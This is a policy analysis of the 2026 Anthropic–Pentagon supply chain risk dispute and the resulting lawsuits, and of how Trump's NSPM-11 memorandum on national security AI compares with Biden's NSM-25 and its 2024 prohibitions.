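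Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But he gave the Department of Defense and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

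Agencies began to comply that day, although Trump did not issue an executive order or a memorandum. The General Services Administration removed Claude from its USAi platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury followed on Monday. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Agencies can stop using a product much faster than they can start, because stopping requires no solicitation, security review or new money.

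Lin found that the only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms and asked for an approval role, and grew further when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned a military operation. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said they were "very close".

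Hegseth relied on similar laws that let the department exclude a supplier to protect its systems, and the differences between the two laws decided the lawsuits.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 concern about attacks through foreign-made technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
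| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | A longer list that includes "manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25, 2026) |

Trump's order to civilian agencies was not based on either law. Lin also found nothing in section 3252 that lets a defense secretary bar contractors from buying a company's products for work unrelated to the military.

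### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. It needed two cases because the 2018 law gives an excluded company 60 days to seek review in the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic and the designation under section 3252. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means and did not require it to use Claude. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

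On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, made under the 2018 law, so the Pentagon could continue to exclude Claude despite Lin's injunction. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing military purchases from a courtroom during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court agreed to hear the case quickly. At the argument on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic might be reason enough for the label, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

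In her final ruling on August 27, Lin decided for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had punished the company for protected speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused section 3252. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

Much of her reasoning concerned how Claude works. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems, or see what the military asks it. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before using. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison"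 a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

Katsas reached the opposite result in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on September 25, and Rao joined him. He read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do something the department needs, even for good reasons. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas answered the point about frozen models by saying that the Pentagon will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes the behavior of each one when training it.

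He largely rejected Anthropic's procedural and free-speech claims. He held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless because the company had since presented its arguments and Hegseth had rejected them on June 3. He agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that words such as "sabotage", which appear beside "manipulate" in the statute, point to deceptive acts, and that Congress did not mean to cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the label.

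Her reading seems closer to the law's purpose. Every lab decides during training what its models will refuse to do, so under Katsas's definition a defense secretary could find a supply chain risk in any of them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. But Katsas's reading follows the broader wording that Congress chose in 2018, and judges usually defer more to the government on national security.

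The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because that law has a narrower definition. The judges disagreed mainly about motive. Lin decided that officials wanted to punish public criticism, while Katsas decided that they were reacting to a refused contract term.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. On November 20, with the petition still pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive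 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on only three major cases since 2018, and full appeals courts grant very few such petitions.

As a result, going into December 2026, civilian agencies were allowed to buy Claude, and defense contractors were allowed to use it for non-military work. But Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon was allowed to remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it on defense work.

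### What the other labs accepted

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. In an internal memo later published by the news site The Information, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just gained from his company's loss. Lin quoted the memo but did not reproduce OpenAI's terms or judge whether Amodei was right.

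The phrase suggests that OpenAI relied at least partly on technical controls, while Anthropic relied on its contract. Anthropic's ban was a legal promise by the department, but the company could not see whether the military kept it. A filter or a model trained to refuse can stop a request without relying on a promise, but only if it detects what the user is doing. The Pentagon can also press a lab to weaken such controls, as the disputed wording on "minimal refusal rates" in OpenAI's contract paperwork suggests.

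Hegseth announced xAI's arrangement during a visit to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes a plan to put Grok on both classified and unclassified military networks, and mentions no special limits on its use.

Google had probably accepted terms similar to "all lawful uses," at least for unclassified work. Its Gemini model had been on GenAI.mil since December 2025, and officials had told Anthropic that joining the platform meant accepting all lawful uses. Hegseth told Amodei that many of the department's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but he did not name them. After July 8, Hegseth's strategy required the all-lawful-uses clause in every lab's contract, which left the labs less room to negotiate different limits.

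Four days after Anthropic sued, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit, writing in their personal capacities. They filed again in April. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly debating the risks of AI. Far fewer employees took part in these filings than in the 2018 Google protests over Maven. The filings are evidence that some people disagreed with their employers' choice or feared for their own freedom to speak, but they are little evidence of what most staff thought.

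### Coercion or an ordinary contract dispute

The case for calling this coercion is that Hegseth named a penalty, set a deadline and imposed the penalty when Anthropic refused. The penalty also went far beyond the contract. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that banning Anthropic from unrelated business looked like an attempt to make a public example of it. She added that officials did not behave as if they feared sabotage. Michael was still negotiating a day after the designation. In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, reportedly began using the model.

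Supporters of the government think Anthropic wanted military business on terms no military could accept. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a pro-Trump think tank that filed the only brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, said that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations" once its product is part of military systems. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* treats the episode partly as a lesson for lawyers who negotiate defense contracts, and compares it to the tensions over Maven. The strongest legal support for the supporters' view is Katsas's finding that Anthropic was excluded because of the refused term.

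Both accounts are partly right, because they fit different stages of the dispute. Until February 24, the two sides were negotiating a contract and disagreed about a term, which is common. The usual next step would have been to end the contract, and the legal blog Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* noted that the department did not simply wind down the relationship. The department used a security law against a company that had offered to help it leave. Katsas's ruling makes one part of that penalty lawful, but the penalty can still put pressure on a company. His explanation is a more specific warning to other labs than Lin's, because it means that refusing a contract term can be enough to bring a penalty.

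Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, compared with the $2 million or so that the Pentagon had first committed to it. A lab that would not change its policy for a $2 million payment might well do so to avoid a loss that large. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. One of them, CCIA, said in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling left contractors more uncertain about what could count as a risk.

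This is strong evidence that by 2026 the government was using penalties as one way to influence labs, and Trump wrote one into the memorandum he signed that June. There is weaker evidence that the penalties worked. Anthropic lost the business but kept its two limits. It had made its concessions before Hegseth's threat, while trying to get Claude onto GenAI.mil. OpenAI may have signed its deal because it feared similar treatment, but it had wanted Pentagon work since at least January 2024, and the government had just thrown out OpenAI's main competitor on classified networks.

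The dispute explains even less about why labs took up defense work in 2024, because nobody had threatened Anthropic when it began offering Claude to intelligence and defense agencies that year, with limits on use. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare for about two years. In that time it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Lin found no record of a supply chain concern before March 2, 2026. The threat in 2026 was serious partly because Anthropic had entered the market early and had customers there to lose.

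## June to December 2026: Trump's replacement memorandum compared with Biden's

Trump signed NSPM-11, the replacement for NSM-25, on June 5, 2026, fourteen weeks after he ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had mainly feared that Anthropic might cut off a model during an operation, and the new memorandum required every military and intelligence agency to prevent companies from doing this. Trump left most of the details to officials, who had until September 3 or October 3 to write them. By early December there was no public sign of the three documents that matter most to the labs: a revised directive on autonomous weapons, a policy to replace the 2024 Framework, and new purchasing procedures.

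### The four pillars

The memorandum applies to what Trump called the national security enterprise, which includes the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or has some other national security role. In the text the White House released, the policy has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

Adoption means finding the missions where AI would help and removing unnecessary barriers to its use. Trump wanted the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Unlike Biden, he did not define a frontier model, so agencies can decide which products qualify.

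Under adaptation, agencies should start with commercial or open-source AI from a range of large and small suppliers. They may customize a model or build their own if security or the mission rules out an ordinary commercial product, and they should share the results with other agencies where possible. Trump's April 2025 purchasing orders ranked these options the same way.

Assurance requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, controllable and steerable. A model that translates intercepted phone calls for an agency is reliable if it translates ordinary recordings correctly, and robust if it remains accurate with a bad line and an unfamiliar dialect. It is controllable if analysts can notice and correct its mistakes, and steerable if the agency can shape its internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives". Steerability is the property most likely to cause friction with a lab, because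 labs train their models to refuse some requests and an agency could treat a refusal as evidence that it cannot steer the model.

Under the accountability pillar, agencies may not build or use AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and they may not use it to build in an ideological slant. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance at every level.

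### Who can switch off a deployed model

The rule against cutting off a model is part of the assurance pillar. It covers any AI system that missions depend on and requires agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to prevent the system's use, disable it, degrade it or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This wording could mean that only modifications need approval, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that disabling or degrading a system needs it too.

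Taken literally, the word "capability" means an agency would have to run its own copy of the model on computers the lab can't reach. A lab that runs a model in its own data center can always switch it off, even if doing so would breach a contract. But Trump allowed "contractual clauses or other means", so officials may well accept a contractual promise for ordinary cloud services.

The rule may change little on classified networks. In its California lawsuit, Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. A lab in that position already lacks most of the control that Trump wanted to remove.

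Updates are a bigger problem because labs replace their models often, and NSPM-11 requires the government to know about and approve each material change to a system that missions depend on. If approval takes months, troops will be using an old model, which conflicts with Hegseth's 30-day target for new releases. The lab may also have to support a version it has withdrawn for everyone else.

It is unclear whether the rule covers a lab's own limits on use. An official could argue that a lab "prevents use" of a system by training it to refuse certain requests. The lab could reply that the model still behaves exactly as it did when the agency tested and bought it. A limit that exists only in a contract is a different case, because it is a promise by the customer and doesn't physically stop any use. Hegseth's phrase "any lawful use" does not appear in the memorandum.

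### Ending contracts over a "pattern of conduct"

Trump told agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. They can terminate a contract for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform and may leave it owing money, or for convenience, which assigns no fault and normally requires the government to pay for the work already done.

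Many readers took this as a penalty for labs that restrict military use. The law firm Crowell & Moring described the targets as AI companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products". Given the dispute with Anthropic, this is probably what Trump had in mind, but the text is vaguer and broader. A lab that refused one clause in one negotiation would not obviously have shown a repeated pattern. The pillars also cover ideological bias, so an agency might try to use the clause against a lab whose models it considers politically slanted, even on the national security systems that Vought had exempted from his rules on bias.

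Trump did not define a pattern, set a minimum number of incidents or create a procedure for a company to answer the accusation. The termination clause has no deadline, so agency heads could act immediately. Three days after the signing, *Small Wars Journal* (2026), an online military publication, mistakenly listed terminations among the tasks due within 90 days.

The clause also covers contracts on which such a company is a subcontractor. Labs often sell to the Pentagon this way, through a larger contractor such as Palantir. Because the larger contractor could lose its own contract over the lab's behavior, it would have a good reason to drop the lab before that happens.

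Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year if they need the company for national security. Trump's examples include urgent operations, testing, and sharing intelligence about threats. The agency head must personally report each exception in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. An agency could use such an exception to study or use a powerful model from a lab that is out of favor.

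The duty to terminate applies to officials responsible for military, intelligence and other national security systems, so it is narrower than Trump's February order against Anthropic, which applied to every federal agency.

### The two memoranda side by side

| | NSM-25 (Biden, October 2024) | NSPM-11 (Trump, June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Adopt AI faster for national security, keep it safe and trustworthy, and shape international rules | Adopt AI faster for national security and keep it available in a conflict |
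| Source of limits on use | Human rights, civil liberties, privacy and international law | The Constitution, US privacy law and the chain of command |
| Prohibited uses | A detailed list in the Framework | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Testing | Voluntary tests for public dangers, classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks, and agencies' own tests | Agencies' own tests, using methods from the NSA and the intelligence director |
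| Commerce Department | Labs' main contact and leader of the voluntary tests | No role |
| Labs' own limits on use | Not addressed | Not named, but no company may be able to prevent use of a system that missions depend on |
| Purchasing | Proposals for simpler rules within 210 days | Revised procedures for buying from several vendors within 120 days |
| Penalties for vendors | None | Termination for a repeated pattern of contrary conduct |
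| Link to civilian rules | As consistent as possible with M-24-10 and its successors | As consistent as appropriate with M-25-21 |

Trump's memorandum does not mention human rights or international law. The laws of war still bind American forces, and the memorandum requires AI systems to operate under applicable law. The change affects uses that are legal but troubling. Under Biden's Framework, a lawful use could count as high-impact because it might damage international norms or democratic values. The agency then had to apply extra safeguards, but Trump's memorandum has no comparable test.

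On diplomacy, Biden had sought shared international norms for AI, but Trump told the Secretary of State to work out how to share findings about foreign AI threats with allies.

The most detailed early assessment of testing under Trump's memorandum was *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argued that Trump had moved testing from a civilian standards body to the security agencies and made it a condition of the contract. He approved of the change, provided that the agencies build the means to check models properly.

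NSPM-11 does not mention the Commerce Department, whose secretary is not among the officials Trump addressed, and this supports Nguyen. But he overstated the move, because the two presidents mostly asked for different tests. Biden had asked the AI Safety Institute to look for public dangers and left each agency to judge whether a model suited its own missions. NSPM-11 covers only mission testing and the security of the systems themselves. By rescinding NSM-25, Trump also ended Biden's orders to the NSA and the Energy Department to run classified tests for cyber and nuclear dangers.

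Those tests may continue on another basis. CAISI still had its interagency testing group, and Crowell & Moring reported that Trump signed an order on June 2 creating a voluntary scheme for the most advanced models. Labs can therefore expect questions from civilian officials about dangers to the public and from security agencies about whether their products work.

Nguyen also listed "independent evaluation" among the memorandum's tools, but the memorandum does not require it. The earlier Framework had called for it, though only "to the extent practicable".

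### How much stayed the same

Michael Horowitz, who formerly ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, saw "more continuity than change". He was largely right about purchasing. Both presidents wanted the government to get frontier models quickly and saw slow buying procedures as one obstacle. Both also wanted more suppliers, although Biden stressed companies that were new to government and Trump stressed having several vendors at once.

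Trump's instructions on purchasing were more direct than Biden's. Trump told the Defense Secretary and the intelligence chiefs to revise their own procedures, whereas Biden had only asked a working group for proposals.

Trump also continued the government's help for the labs. Biden had made foreign spying on AI developers an intelligence priority, and Trump told the security agencies to form partnerships with willing companies by October 3. The agencies could share intelligence about threats, help vet employees and improve the protection of data centers. Trump singled out malicious distillation, in which an outsider sends a model many questions and trains a copy on the answers.

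The White House fact sheet, however, calls NSM-25 an outdated document full of "ideological mandates" that fostered dependence on single vendors. NSM-25 did impose duties on bias and civil rights, which are presumably the mandates in question. The charge about vendors has little basis in the text, which names no supplier and asks for more competition. The memorandum did encourage agencies to share AI systems, which can concentrate business on one supplier, but the White House gave no example of NSM-25 having this effect.

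The Pentagon was also buying AI from several vendors before Trump signed the memorandum. The same fact sheet cites agreements that the department announced in May 2026 with eight AI companies for its classified networks. NSPM-11 confirmed the existing policy of using several vendors, so those agreements aren't evidence that the memorandum worked.

Horowitz's judgment fits the rest of the memorandum less well. The power to end contracts over a company's conduct is new, and so is the rule against companies controlling deployed systems. Trump also removed the list of things agencies were not allowed to do with AI, which is the biggest change for the public.

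### The fate of the 2024 prohibitions

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". He did not name the Framework, but Biden had ordered it in NSM-25 and released the two together, so the phrase almost certainly includes it. The repeal took effect at once, but the replacement policy was not due for another 90 days. M-25-21 could not serve as the interim policy because it excludes national security systems.

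Some agency rules may have survived in the meantime. Trump told agencies to update their own policies after officials issued the new guidance, which suggests he expected existing policies to stay in use until then. But if an agency's policy existed only to carry out the Framework, its lawyers could reasonably treat it as "associated guidance".

| Prohibited in the 2024 Framework | Closest rule in NSPM-11 |
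|---|---|
| Removing a human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions | None |
| Unlawfully suppressing free speech | Ban on censoring free speech |
| Tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional rights | Ban on unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Unlawfully disadvantaging people because of race, sex or religion | General duty to respect the Constitution and civil liberties |
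| Inferring religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometrics alone | None |
| Inferring emotions without a lawful and justified reason | None |
| Letting AI make the final decision on immigration status | None |
| Relying on AI estimates of civilian casualties without rigorous testing and oversight | General duty to test AI systems |
| Circulating an intelligence assessment written entirely by a language model without a warning | None |

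Conduct with an empty place in the table may still be illegal. Discrimination law and the Constitution apply whether or not a memorandum repeats them, so removing the prohibitions that covered only conduct done "unlawfully" made the least difference. Trump's rule on speech is slightly broader than Biden's because it bans even lawful censorship.

The loss is greater where the Framework went beyond existing law. No government-wide rule now forbids an analyst from guessing people's religion from their faces, or from circulating a report without disclosing that a chatbot wrote it. Under NSPM-11, the analyst's commander has to decide whether this is acceptable. If the agency bought the model on "any lawful use" terms, the lab can't object.

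The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, made this its main complaint. Four days after the signing, EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump paid "lip service" to rights and gave agencies little idea of how to protect them. This criticism is accurate for the memorandum itself, which lists no high-impact uses and requires no assessment of a system's effect on rights.

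EPIC gave less weight to Trump's order for a replacement policy that would follow M-25-21 closely, to the extent appropriate. A policy that did so would restore many of the Framework's safeguards, such as testing before use, but not its outright prohibitions. This answer to EPIC depends on the policy existing, and it grew weaker after September 3. EPIC also claimed that most of the memorandum runs contrary to protecting rights, which is hard to reconcile with its many provisions on hiring, training and computers.

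EPIC had a stronger argument about the phrase "American citizens", which Trump used to describe whose privacy the law protects. Privacy rules for intelligence agencies generally protect "US persons", a category that includes permanent residents. As EPIC pointed out, a memorandum can't take away rights that come from the Constitution or a statute. But an official who reads only the memorandum might conclude that noncitizens in the United States matter less. A U.S. Senate (2026) bill from the same month refers to "United States persons" in a similar passage, so Trump could have used the broader term.

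### Humans in nuclear decisions

The best-known of Biden's 2024 prohibitions barred AI from replacing humans in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Trump repealed that public rule, and the public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. Trump also ordered a classified annex, and that annex or the military's own nuclear procedures may require human involvement. The repeal is therefore not evidence that the United States has given AI any part in a launch decision.

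Congress had put a weaker principle into law in December 2024, two months after Biden issued the Framework. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, it is US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include checking messages from commanders and "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. The section remains in force because Trump could not repeal a statute by memorandum.

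However, Section 1638 is a statement of policy that gives no official a specific duty, and it covers less than the Framework did. Suppose an AI system combined radar warnings and told the president that missiles were coming, with no human checking the result. The Framework prohibited this because its rule covered informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. Section 1638 mainly covers what happens after the president decides, so the same system might comply with it.

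On June 10, five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense bill for fiscal 2027. The draft would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If enacted, the ban would be harder to remove than Biden's, because a later president could not withdraw it alone. Like Biden's, it covers the decision but not the information behind it. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

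The ban was not law by early December, when Congress was still working on the final text. As of October, the full House had passed its defense authorization bill, but the Senate version had only come out of committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

### Accountability and trust

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that has asked Congress for stronger rules on military AI, liked the memorandum more than EPIC did. In a statement reported by Rocco in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the memorandum "an important step" and praised its attention to technical staff, secure computing, testing and updated guidance on autonomous weapons.

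All of these are in the text. Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists, and ordered a training curriculum for security staff. He also asked for a reserve of outside experts to help the government when needed. ARI had earlier criticized the Pentagon for neglecting AI talent, so it had reason to be pleased. But the computing facilities and research depend on money from Congress, and Carson was praising an update to the weapons rules that nobody outside the government had seen. Trump did not specify whether the new rules should be stricter or looser.

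Crowell & Moring was worried about the reserve of experts because Trump did not explain how it would work. The firm asked whether companies might feel they had to lend staff to keep their government business. The memorandum describes the reserve only as a way to support federal efforts "as needed".

Horowitz approved of Trump's emphasis on accountability. He thought the right way to govern military AI was to keep humans responsible for it, which he said experts from both parties had advocated for years. But he doubted who would enforce it, writing that such a system works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks, and that many in Congress did not trust this White House to do so.

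The text of NSPM-11 makes that doubt more serious. If a commander misuses AI, a superior in the same chain of command has to deal with it. Exceptions for vendors go to the president's advisers. The memorandum also omits the Framework's annual civil liberties reports and its protection for employees who reported misuse. Trump left reporting requirements to the policy that was due in September.

Nguyen thought the unresolved question was who decides which uses are lawful: the lab, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress. He wanted Congress to decide. NSPM-11 leaves that decision to agency heads and commanders, at least until a court or a new law overrules them.

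### Directive 3000.09 after September 3

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and told him to review it every year after that. The current version, from January 2023, does not ban autonomous weapons. Its central requirement is that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it also requires senior officials to review some weapons.

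The Pentagon has described this more strongly than the wording allows. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the directive defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. An operator who activates such a weapon has used judgment, but is not in the loop for each attack.

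A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgment. Outsiders would have trouble checking the answer because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

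The revision could affect even labs that never work on drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A frontier model is much more likely to sort images or suggest targets within that chain than to steer a missile. If Hegseth adopted this definition, some of the labs' software might need the same high-level review as a weapon. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) preferred a more modest update and complained that people still could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

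No revised version had been published by early December. The revision has probably been delayed rather than issued secretly, because the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) was cleared for public release, and the department would normally publish its successor too. The 2023 rules presumably still apply.

Congress has added some oversight. The defense act of December 2025 gives lawmakers more information about the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons, including its legal analysis, according to Lawfare, a legal news site. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would go much further, writing the existing review into law and requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would also have to record how weapons select targets, and collect reports of failures and near misses. Its operational testing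 office would check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

### The missing governance and purchasing rules

The policy to replace the Framework was also due on September 3. Trump assigned it to the budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets cybersecurity standards for classified and military systems. He soon reorganized that committee, rescinding directives from 1990 and 2022 and giving it new work with deadlines of 30 to 120 days, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. The reorganization may have slowed the AI policy. The committee's experience is in protecting systems from intruders, which does little to prepare it to decide when AI may label someone a suspected terrorist.

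Neither the policy nor a summary of it seems to be public. Trump did not require officials to publish it, so they may have finished it and kept it internal. On October 22, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still asked lawmakers to put AI safeguards in the defense bill. A secret policy could restrain officials, but the public would not know which of the 2024 safeguards had returned.

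The new purchasing procedures were due on October 3, but there is no public record of them either. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported related Pentagon guidance that took effect on September 8, but it covers how the department writes software with AI's help, not purchasing. The addition of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil fit Trump's call for several vendors, but the Pentagon had planned it before he signed the memorandum.

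The Pentagon moved ahead with autonomous weapons despite the absence of new procedures. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained a schedule dated November 30 and described it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The schedule calls for the Pentagon to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and for the command to start work by October 1. The milestones she listed cover career paths for robotics specialists and talks with Congress about new powers, but not the overdue revision of Directive 3000.09.
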